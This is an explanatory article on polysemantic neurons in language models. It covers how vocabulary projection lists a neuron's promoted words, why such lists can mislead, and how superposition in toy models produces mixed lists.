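# Polysemantic neurons in language models: mixed lists of promoted words and the limits of one-concept labels

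## What a neuron in a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Much of its computation happens in small units called neurons, and even a modest model has hundreds of thousands of them. Early work in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, tried to understand networks by working out what each neuron does.

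Some neurons can be described well by a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the ideal case as a neuron whose output is large wherever the word "blue" appears in the text and near zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes that output, the model shifts towards or away from blue-related words. Many other neurons are active on several kinds of text with no visible connection, or raise the probability of words that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, which means "having many meanings".

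### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, not words. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. To predict what comes next, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, and it can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

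p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "car", "motorcycle" and "carnival", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding 1 to the logit of "carnival" raises its probability to 21 per cent and lowers the other two to 58 and 21, although their logits have not changed. Adding 1 to all three logits instead leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so promoting a token means raising its logit relative to the others.

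Before any logit exists, the model builds up an internal state. At each position in the text it holds a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it, and does so in two steps: an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and then an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. If h is the residual stream after a layer, and h′ the stream between that layer's two steps, then

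h′ = h_previous + Attention(h_previous)

h = h′ + MLP(h′)

In these formulas, each component only adds to the stream, so after the last layer the vector at a position is the starting representation plus everything the components have added. (Real models also rescale the vector at several points, which Barez and colleagues leave out of their formulas for simplicity.) A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into logits. Because the vector is a sum, one can isolate a single component's addition and see which tokens it promotes.

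### What a neuron reads and what it writes

The neurons in this report are the units of a model's MLP layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 of them in each layer, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). For comparison, Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

Both models use a gated MLP:

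MLP(x) = W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

The vector x is the residual stream at one position. W_gate, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights learned in training. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

The formula is easier to follow for one neuron at a time. Each neuron owns one row of W_gate, one row of W_in and one column of W_out, which makes three vectors, each as long as the residual stream. The first two do the reading. The neuron takes the dot product of x with each of them, a number that is large and positive when x points the same way as the weights, and from these it computes its activation:

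a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The neuron's only effect is to add a × w_out, a multiple of its third vector, to the residual stream. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore call w_gate and w_in "readers" and w_out the "writer". These terms are useful figures of speech for multiplication and addition.

Llama 3 applies a function σ to the gate product, multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the gate product. Suppose the gate product is 3, which σ turns into about 2.86. Multiplying this by an "in" product of 0.5 gives an activation of 1.43, while an "in" product of −0.5 gives −1.43. If the gate product is −3 instead, σ turns it into about −0.14, and an "in" product of 0.5 gives an activation near zero (−0.07). So the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the "in" weights mostly determine the sign of its activation.

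A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect, so the neuron suppresses the tokens it would otherwise promote and promotes those it would otherwise suppress. Avrahamy and colleagues show this in neuron 9005 of layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. On a line of program code full of comparisons and minus signs, the neuron's activation is +2.76, and its output weights promote words such as "negative" and "positive". On a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817", the activation is −4.53, and the same weights, with their effect reversed, promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

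Older and simpler models lack the gate. Each of their neurons has one reading vector and one writing vector, and σ acts on the single reading. In both designs, the writing vector w_out stays the same for every text, and only the activation that multiplies it changes. The tokens a neuron promotes, meaning those whose logits its output weights raise most when the activation is positive, therefore form a single list that holds for every text.

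A hypothetical neuron's list of promoted words might contain the name of a consumer electronics brand, together with words for motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals. Real lists can be just as odd, but nobody is known to have documented a neuron with this one, and any figures attached to it are invented.

### Two senses of "polysemantic"

Here, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as "motorcycles". A feature is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Concepts and features need not match. Usage of these terms varies, and Barez and colleagues let "concept" cover units of information with no natural human description, and use "feature" for the geometric structure that carries a concept inside the model. They also warn that a network may represent things for which people have no words.

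A neuron is monosemantic if it corresponds to a single feature, and polysemantic if it corresponds to several unrelated ones. This definition doesn't specify whether the features are in the inputs that activate the neuron or the outputs it promotes. Most definitions are based on the inputs. AISafety.info, an introductory site, calls a neuron monosemantic if only one feature can make it strongly active, and polysemantic if any of several can. A mixed list of promoted words shows that a neuron promotes unrelated outputs, but doesn't by itself show which texts activate it.

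A neuron might be active on one narrow kind of text but promote a mix of unrelated words, or be active on a mix of unrelated texts but promote one kind of word. Under the stricter definition used by Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations also changes the model's behaviour in ways associated with both. The neuron with the five-part list has not been shown to meet this definition, because its inputs are unknown.

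Unrelated inputs, such as a motorcycle review and a toy catalogue, can each activate a neuron on their own, but the neuron always promotes its unrelated output words together. If a sentence about a motorcycle rally activates the illustrative neuron, its output promotes words for toys and carnivals along with words for motorcycles, in the same proportions as for any other input. Other parts of the network have to separate the right word from the wrong ones.

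*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) counts the concepts among the tokens that a neuron's output promotes most, in GPT-2 and a model called WikiLM. The average was more than one concept per neuron, compared with about half a concept for random vectors with the same mean and spread. This comparison matters because people are good at finding themes in any list of words. An average above one also means that some neurons must promote at least two concepts, but it doesn't show how different those concepts are. They could be as closely related as "cars" and "motorcycles", which would not be puzzling.

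Avrahamy and colleagues document a stranger case, neuron 6528 in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Its input weights align with words for riding and for animals that people ride. When they split its output weights into parts with one theme each, they found parts for riding ("ride", "bike", "motorcycle"), parents ("mother", "father") and machinery ("mechanical", "mechanism"). They report that the neuron promotes the parent words and suppresses the other two groups. Riding and parenthood seem unrelated, yet both appear in this neuron's weights. These three parts are a selection from a longer decomposition, and the themes come from splitting the weights rather than from reading the neuron's top words.

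### The cases that made the problem known

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, traces observations of polysemantic neurons back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Several later studies of image networks reported neurons that fire on unrelated things. For language, the post cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small model.

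The stock example of a polysemantic neuron comes from an image classifier, Inception v1. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and is familiar from the line of research on circuits that *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, introduced. AISafety.info also lists cat legs. The example stuck because the problem is easy to see. Someone who had looked only at the cat pictures would have called it a cat neuron, and would have had good evidence for that label.

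In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied about the smallest language model that still has polysemantic neurons. It has a single layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP. One of those neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to look for better units of analysis than neurons.

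Another neuron in the same model, number 489, responds to various languages other than English, and the tokens it promotes most are also mixed, including Russian and Korean ones. Bricken and colleagues found it when they searched all 512 neurons for the one whose activity best matched Arabic script. Although it was the best match, Arabic made up only a small fraction of what it responded to.

### One meaning or several?

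Neuron 489 also gives reason to doubt the label "polysemantic", since "languages other than English" could be a single, broad meaning.

AISafety.info describes a way to test whether the cat-and-car neuron stands for something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If it does, other sleek things should activate it too, and a large set of generated images that activate it strongly should include snakes and ferrets. According to the site, researchers have run experiments of this kind on such neurons and found only cats and cars. This is decent evidence against sleekness, but it counts against other shared meanings only to the extent that they would also have produced a third kind of image.

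In other cases, a single label fits a neuron described as responding to several concepts. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a unit in a language model's projection layer, not an MLP, that is associated with the word "race". Five-word inputs constructed to maximize its activation contained words from both horse racing and motorbike racing, whereas a search through ordinary text had found only horse racing. The paper treats this as one neuron attending to different concepts, but "racing" easily covers both.

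*Polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises from cases like that. Its author looked through neurons in GPT-2 XL and found hardly any that were mixed in the cat-and-car way. Many stood for something abstract that takes many forms in text, such as the closing remarks of a sales email, a group of performers, or near-science-fiction fears like 5G conspiracies. This is one person's exploration, and people who look for a unifying idea will often find one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports the opposite, based on a systematic analysis of several models and datasets. Even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently behaved polysemantically.

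Naming what the words in a mixed list have in common can't settle whether the neuron has one meaning or several. If models represent things that people have no words for, failing to find a name is only weak evidence against a single meaning. Finding a name is also weak evidence of a single meaning, because a broad enough phrase will cover almost anything. The brand, the motorcycles, the cars, the toys and the carnivals could all be grouped as things people spend money on for fun, but they could also reflect several unrelated features that share one set of output weights.

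## How the list of promoted words is computed, and what it omits

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's unembedding matrix gives the neuron's list of promoted words. This single multiplication uses no text.

### From output weights to a sorted list

Let w stand for the neuron's output weights and U for the unembedding. The vector w has d entries, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and U has d rows and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying them gives

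z = wU

which has one entry per token. A token's entry, its score, is the dot product of w with that token's column of U. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest produces the list, with the promoted tokens at the top and the suppressed ones at the bottom. Researchers call this procedure vocabulary projection. In GPT-2 Small it turns 768 weights into 50,257 scores.

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions and the illustrative neuron's output weights were (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). If the column for "motorcycle" is (1, −0.5, 1), its score is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. A column of (0.6, −1, 0) gives "carnival" a score of 0.5, and a column of (−0.4, 0.5, 1) gives "invoice" a score of −0.2. The sorted list is "motorcycle", "carnival", "invoice".

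The scores z_t are per unit of activation. When its activation is a, the neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. Because the dot product is linear, this adds a × z_t to the logit of token t. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so each token's probability is multiplied by exp(a × z_t) before renormalization.

### What people found in the lists

The practice of reading single neurons this way goes back to the 2022 paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Earlier work had found patterns in what upper-layer neurons promote, and this paper extended the idea to all layers, with people reading the lists. Graduate students in natural language processing examined ten random neurons from each layer, 160 in WikiLM and 120 in GPT-2. For each neuron, they looked for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 highest-scoring tokens. They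 classed each pattern as semantic (such as mammals), syntactic (such as past-tense verbs) or, in WikiLM only, names. Each neuron took them 8.5 minutes on average. One GPT-2 neuron's list had a clear food and drink theme, with "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi" near the top.

The students matched 55.1% of the top tokens in WikiLM to a concept, and about 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors, the figures were 22.7% and 16%. These are shares of tokens, not neurons, so they don't measure how many neurons had no concept at all. The average number of concepts per neuron was 1.5 in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

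Those totals understate the gap between real and random vectors. In WikiLM, the random vectors yielded no semantic or syntactic patterns, only names, which make up a large part of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, semantic concepts covered 24.9% of the real neurons' top tokens and 4% of the random vectors'. Still, nearly half the top tokens in WikiLM and well over half in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. The paper argues that the students missed some patterns because they saw words and word fragments without context, and because a theme such as villages near European rivers takes some knowledge to spot.

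On one completed annotation sheet, for a WikiLM neuron, the annotator assigned 24 of the 30 words to position and direction ("front", "rear", "aft", "north") and three to naming ("Name", "surname", "name"), one fewer than the four that the instructions required. The annotator left "hind" unassigned, and the dictionary note supplied with it described a kind of fish.

The threshold of four affects how many concepts are counted in a mixed list. This protocol would count five concepts if the brand, motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals each accounted for six of the illustrative neuron's top 30 tokens, but none if each accounted for only two or three.

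### A neuron for "an"

Some neurons have much cleaner lists. Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, for example, promotes "an". Its output weights have a far higher dot product with "an" than with almost any other token, and the exceptions include other spellings, such as "An".

The people who discovered this neuron wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the next word. With some difficulty, they found a prompt about picking an apple for which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict "a". They then ran the lemon prompt again, replacing one neuron's activation with its value from the apple prompt, a technique called activation patching. Patching neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Patching the whole layer restored 49%, so the layer's other neurons had almost no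 net effect.

That result covers one pair of prompts, but the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They found that "an" was the top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The weights, the intervention and the behaviour on ordinary text therefore all support the same conclusion, which is about as strong as the evidence for a neuron's role gets.

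A search for neurons tied to other words gave less clear results. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 looked like a neuron for "though", but its activation tracked predictions of "though" poorly. It also promoted "however", which was easy to miss when searching for only one word, although both words were near the top of the list.

### A push is not a prediction

A word high on the list gets a larger logit when the neuron fires, but it may still be unlikely. Suppose the neuron's scores are 0.7 for "motorcycle" and 0.5 for "carnival" (both invented). At activation 2, it adds 1.4 and 1.0 to their logits, which multiplies their probabilities by about 4.06 and 2.72 before normalization. If the context had already given "motorcycle" a probability of 5% and "carnival" 0.001%, then, ignoring the other tokens the neuron boosts, "motorcycle" would rise to about 17.6% and "carnival" to 0.0024%, or about once in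 42,000 attempts. Even if all other logits stayed fixed, the neuron would have to add about 11.5 to the logit of "carnival" to bring it to 50%, which would take an activation of 23.

A neuron can also make a promoted word less probable by boosting other tokens more. Suppose "car" has a score of 0.9 and, in a different context, starts at 60% while "motorcycle" starts at 5%. At activation 2, "car" rises to about 87%, and "motorcycle" falls to 4.8% even though its logit rises by 1.4.

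Each neuron is also one of thousands that write to the stream at the same position. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* ranks neurons by the size of their activation times the length of their output weights. In most layers, the ten highest-ranked neurons at a position account for about 5% of the layer's total on this measure. That is a large share for ten neurons out of some four thousand, but the others still account for about 95%.

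### What later layers do with the output

The formula z = wU assumes that the neuron's output goes straight to the unembedding. This is nearly true for a neuron in the last layer, which is why *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restricts its analysis to that layer. An earlier neuron's output also feeds into later attention modules and MLPs, which can add vectors that reinforce or oppose it.

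Later neurons may often suppress words near the top of an earlier neuron's list. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many late-layer neurons that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. The suppressing neurons typically come later than the promoting ones.

Other neurons matter mainly through their effect on later components. Gurnee and colleagues describe some that control how much an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) attends to the first token of the text, which in effect switches the head on or off. Vocabulary projection would produce a list of words for such a neuron too, but the list would not show this role.

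A list from an early layer is usually less reliable than one from a late layer, because the residual stream lines up best with the unembedding in the middle-to-late layers. Avrahamy and colleagues chose to study the 18th and 22nd layers of Llama-3.1-8B for this reason.

### The final normalisation

Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm:

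LN(x) = (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ γ + β

Here m(x) is the mean of the entries of x, Var(x) is their variance, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned vectors. Llama models use a version without the mean or β.

Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ can change the order of a neuron's list, because they change some dimensions of its output more than others. Researchers often allow for γ by multiplying it into the unembedding beforehand. The 2022 paper left normalisation out, but compared each GPT-2 neuron's top 30 tokens with and without it. The overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either list) averaged 64.5%, or 23 to 24 shared tokens out of 30. Normalisation should therefore leave a list's main themes intact, but it might remove any given word.

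Dividing by the square root changes the amount the neuron adds to each logit, but it can't reorder the list because it scales every token's amount equally. The worked example left this step out. If the divisor were 2, the neuron would add 0.7 to the logit of "motorcycle" instead of 1.4, and the probability would rise from 5% to 9.6% instead of to 17.6%.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

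Some neurons affect the output mainly through that division. They have unusually large output weights, yet barely change any logit directly. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so weights with no use should shrink. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons entropy neurons (entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are), and Stolfo and colleagues explained how they work.

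The unembedding responds more strongly to some directions of the residual stream than to others. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by the strength of this response, using singular value decomposition. In GPT-2 Small, the response drops almost to zero after about the first 755 of the 768 directions, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to the remaining dozen or so. Their output makes the residual stream longer without raising any token's logit relative to the others. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

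In the earlier three-token example, halving the logits changes the probabilities from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 51, 31 and 19 per cent. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability is spread more evenly among them.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They repeated the measurement with LayerNorm's divisor held constant, so that the neuron could act only through its direct effect on the logits. The two measurements barely differed for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

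One of the six, neuron 2378, becomes more active when GPT-2 Small processes a passage for the second time and can predict its continuation with high confidence. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first reading, entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which guards against confident errors. Vocabulary projection would still produce 30 top words for it, but they would have almost nothing to do with its function.

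Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The top words on such a neuron's list could easily look like a polysemantic jumble, even though they have their rarity in common. This doesn't explain the illustrative neuron's list well, because words like "cars" and "toys" are too common.

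### The bottom of the list

A negative activation reverses a neuron's effect. At activation −2, the illustrative neuron subtracts 1.4 from the logit of "motorcycle", which lowers the word's probability from 5% to about 1.3%. A negative activation also promotes the words at the bottom of the list, such as "invoice" in the three-dimensional example.

How much this matters depends on the model. WikiLM's activation function never goes below zero. GPT-2's goes no lower than about −0.17, but neurons with negative activations still sometimes rank among the ten largest contributors in a layer. Gated MLPs have no such lower limit, so it makes sense to read both ends of the list for models like Gemma and Llama.

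The bottom of the list can also matter when the activation is positive. Gurnee and colleagues show a GPT-2 neuron that lowers the probability of every year from 1700 to 2050. Someone who read only its top 30 tokens would miss the pattern.

### Tokens with unusually long vectors

A token's score depends on both the length and the direction of its column in the unembedding. The score is the dot product of w and the column, which equals the length of w times the length of the column times the cosine of the angle between them. Within one neuron's list, the length of w is fixed but the column lengths vary, so a token with a long column can outrank one whose column is much better aligned with w. For example, if w has length 1, a token with a column of length 3 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.6, while one with a column of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5.

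Sorting by cosine similarity instead of dot product removes the effect of vector length. The dot product is the right measure of how strongly a neuron affects a token's logit, because the model computes logits with dot products. Cosine similarity is better for finding which tokens the neuron's weights most resemble.

The difference is greatest for "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that the model barely learned about in training and whose vectors can have extreme lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into single-theme parts by searching for directions that affect only a few tokens. Their search kept converging on glitch tokens until they excluded them. Strange fragments near the top of a list may be there only because of the length of their vectors.

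### How concentrated the scores are

Sorting always produces a top 30, even for a neuron that doesn't promote anything in particular. In layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, one neuron's five largest scores by absolute value range from 0.31 down to 0.22 and belong to four forms of "coming" and to "Up". Another neuron's five largest range from 0.08 down to 0.068 and belong to "hazi", "unders", "Lak", "OK" and "igrants". The second list may be little more than the largest values in noise, even though it looks highly polysemantic.

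Vocabulary kurtosis measures this difference with a single number. It treats the scores in z as a distribution over the vocabulary, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Kurt(z) = E[((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴] − 3

E is the average over all tokens. Because of the fourth power, extreme scores dominate. A token two standard deviations from the mean adds 16 to the sum being averaged, and a token 20 standard deviations away adds 160,000. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. A high value therefore means that the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest. The fourth power also discards the sign, so kurtosis can't distinguish promotion from suppression. Avrahamy and colleagues use skewness to tell them apart. It uses the third power instead of the fourth and is positive when the extreme scores are mostly above the mean.

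Gurnee and colleagues had earlier computed vocabulary kurtosis from cosines, while Avrahamy and colleagues use dot products, so their values aren't directly comparable. Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis through the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. It started near zero and rose sharply early on, so training evidently creates the concentration that kurtosis measures. By the end, kurtosis was highest in the middle and final layers.

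Avrahamy and colleagues propose high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron is monosemantic. To test this, they compared neurons that Hong and colleagues had tied to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B.

The separation is clear, but the test is partly circular. The neurons from Hong and colleagues stand out because their vocabulary projections show a single theme, and kurtosis summarises the same kind of list. There is also independent evidence for these neurons, because removing them impairs the model's ability to produce knowledge about their concepts. The percentiles are also less selective than they sound, since one random neuron in ten in Llama-2-7B scores above the median single-concept neuron, and a layer has thousands of neurons.

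A bigger problem for mixed lists is that the formula doesn't use the tokens' meanings. Shuffling the tokens' names would leave a neuron's kurtosis unchanged. In an invented vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose scores follow a bell curve, moving one token's score to 20 times the curve's standard deviation gives a kurtosis of about 3.1. Moving five tokens there instead, one each for the brand, motorcycles, cars, toys and carnivals, gives about 14.6. If high kurtosis meant one concept, the neuron with five unrelated words would look more monosemantic than the neuron with one.

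## How storing more features than neurons produces mixed lists

Superposition is the leading explanation for why training, which reduces a model's prediction errors, can still leave a neuron that raises the logit of "carnival" whenever the text turns to motorcycles. Text has far more features worth representing than a layer has neurons. If features share neurons, the layer can represent more of them, and the small errors that result may hurt predictions less than leaving those features out.

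### A network small enough to analyse

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column W_i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The vector b adds a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

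Nobody has a list of the true features of text, so the data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its chance of being active is therefore p = 1 − S. Each feature also has an importance I_i, which weights its errors in the loss that training minimises:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

One experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the trained network gave the five most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other 15. A network without the ReLU does this no matter how rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, as features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. At the highest rarity, all the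 features shared dimensions.

A network with five features and two dimensions illustrates the pattern. When the features are dense, the network stores two at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon.

### Why rarity makes sharing cheap

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let W = [1, −1] and b = 0, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0, so both outputs are off by 0.5.

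Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p² if the features are independent. Averaged over all inputs, and with both importances set to 1, the loss is p²/3. Storing only the first feature and always guessing the average for the second gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. At p = 0.01, the loss without sharing is roughly a hundred times larger. Sharing is worse only if each feature is active more than four-sevenths of the time.

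As features become rarer, the error from dropping one falls roughly in proportion to p, the probability that a feature is active. The error from having features share neurons falls faster, with p².

The ReLU is essential here because when only the first feature is active, the dot product for the second is −0.8, which the ReLU sets to zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while the best linear readout recovers only half.

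The pentagon also needs a negative b, because its neighbouring directions have a positive dot product, which a ReLU alone would let through. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU also shrinks the correct output, so the network lengthens its direction vectors to compensate.

Features can share neurons with even less interference in higher dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Features stored along these directions interfere only slightly with each other.

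### Which features have to share

Some features in these networks get a dimension to themselves while others share or disappear. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the allocation with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. If W_i is perpendicular to every other direction, only its own term is left and C_i is 1. Two features in an opposite pair each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension, and a feature with no direction has zero. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, giving one feature more means giving others less.

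In the allocation that minimizes the loss, giving a little more capacity to any of the features that share dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of them to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount even when it already has a full dimension, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would be smaller than this amount even when it has none.

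Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. Let v_i be a feature's weight in that sum and λ a threshold that depends on how many dimensions are available. Then, for k above 3,

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) × v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. Here k is the kurtosis of the feature's values across the data, without the subtraction of 3 that vocabulary kurtosis includes. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed amount, k is simply 1/p.

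Suppose p is 1/11, so k is 11. A feature with weight λ gets a full dimension, one with 0.6λ gets half, and one with 0.2λ or less gets nothing. If p falls to 1/101, features with weights above 0.02λ get at least part of a dimension. If k is 3 or less, no features share a dimension.

On this account, the concepts in a mixed list should be moderately important. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that its toy networks represented frequent features better than rare ones. It also found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes how much superposition a network uses. The degree of sharing therefore depends on the training method as well as on the network's data and size.

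### A code with six neurons

In the first toy model, the dimensions of the compressed vector h are not neurons. Its axes are no different from any other directions, because one could rotate h, adjust the weights to match and get identical outputs. To get neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

When features were active at least half the time, each of the five neurons served one feature, and the other five features went unrepresented. At intermediate rarity, some neurons served one feature and others were shared. When features were active 4% of the time or less, the network represented all ten, each by a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

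Elhage and colleagues selected this tidy result by training 1,000 networks per setting and displaying the one with the lowest loss. They also caution that the ReLU on the neurons doesn't help with this task, and that the network learns to avoid the ReLU's effect where possible. The result still shows that training can find the pair code.

An invented code with one more neuron shows how such a solution produces the five-part list. Six neurons form 15 pairs, so they can hold 15 concepts, one per pair. Each neuron is either off or on at activation 1, and an active concept switches on both neurons in its pair. Each neuron belongs to five pairs. Neuron 1 belongs to (1,2) for the brand, (1,3) for motorcycles, (1,4) for cars, (1,5) for toys and (1,6) for carnivals. Pair (3,5) stands for volcanoes.

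Every concept also has an output direction d, a vector of length 1 that raises the logits of its words. Assume that the 15 directions are perpendicular to one another. A neuron's output weights are the sum of the directions of its five concepts:

w₁ = d_brand + d_motorcycles + d_cars + d_toys + d_carnivals

Vocabulary projection applied to w₁ gives a list with five unrelated groups of words. Nothing in the neuron corresponds to "motorcycles" alone.

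When motorcycles are the only active concept, neurons 1 and 3 are on, and the layer adds w₁ + w₃ to the residual stream. Both w₁ and w₃ include the motorcycle direction, so it gets 2 units. The eight other concepts that use neuron 1 or neuron 3 get 1 unit each, and the remaining six get nothing.

| Concepts | Units with motorcycles on | Units with motorcycles and toys on |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles (1,3) | 2 | 2 |
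| Toys (1,5) | 1 | 2 |
| Volcanoes (3,5) | 1 | 2 |
| Brand (1,2), cars (1,4), carnivals (1,6) | 1 | 1 |
| (2,3), (3,4), (3,6) | 1 | 1 |
| (2,5), (4,5), (5,6) | 0 | 1 |
| (2,4), (2,6), (4,6) | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can correct this by subtracting 1 from every amount and applying a ReLU, which leaves motorcycles with 1 unit and everything else with none. The constant b had the same effect in the pentagon. Even without this step, softmax would favour the right words. If each unit adds 1 to a logit, the 2 units for "motorcycle" multiply its probability by about 7.4 before renormalisation, while the 1 unit for "carnival" multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

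Now suppose a text about toy motorcycles activates both concepts, so neurons 1, 3 and 5 are on. Motorcycles and toys each get 2 units, as they should, but volcanoes also get 2, because neurons 3 and 5 are both on. No threshold can remove volcanoes and keep the other two. The same three neurons would be on for motorcycles and volcanoes, for toys and volcanoes, or for all three.

Letting activations add up doesn't solve the problem. Neuron 1 would have an activation of 2, which would give motorcycles and toys 3 units each. Volcanoes, the brand, cars and carnivals would get 2 each, the same as motorcycles get when they appear alone, so a threshold high enough to remove those four would also remove a lone motorcycle.

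How much this matters depends on how often concepts coincide. If the 15 concepts are independent and each is active at 10% of positions, then 57% of the positions with any active concept have more than one. That share falls to about 7% if each concept is active at 1% of positions, and to 0.7% if each is active at 0.1%. Dedicating each of the six neurons to a single concept would prevent any confusion between concepts, but would leave nine of the 15 unrepresented.

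A reader can't tell from neuron 1's fixed list whether its partner is neuron 3, for motorcycles, or neuron 6, for carnivals. They could identify motorcycles from the theme shared by the lists of neurons 1 and 3, but only if they already knew that those two neurons belonged together.

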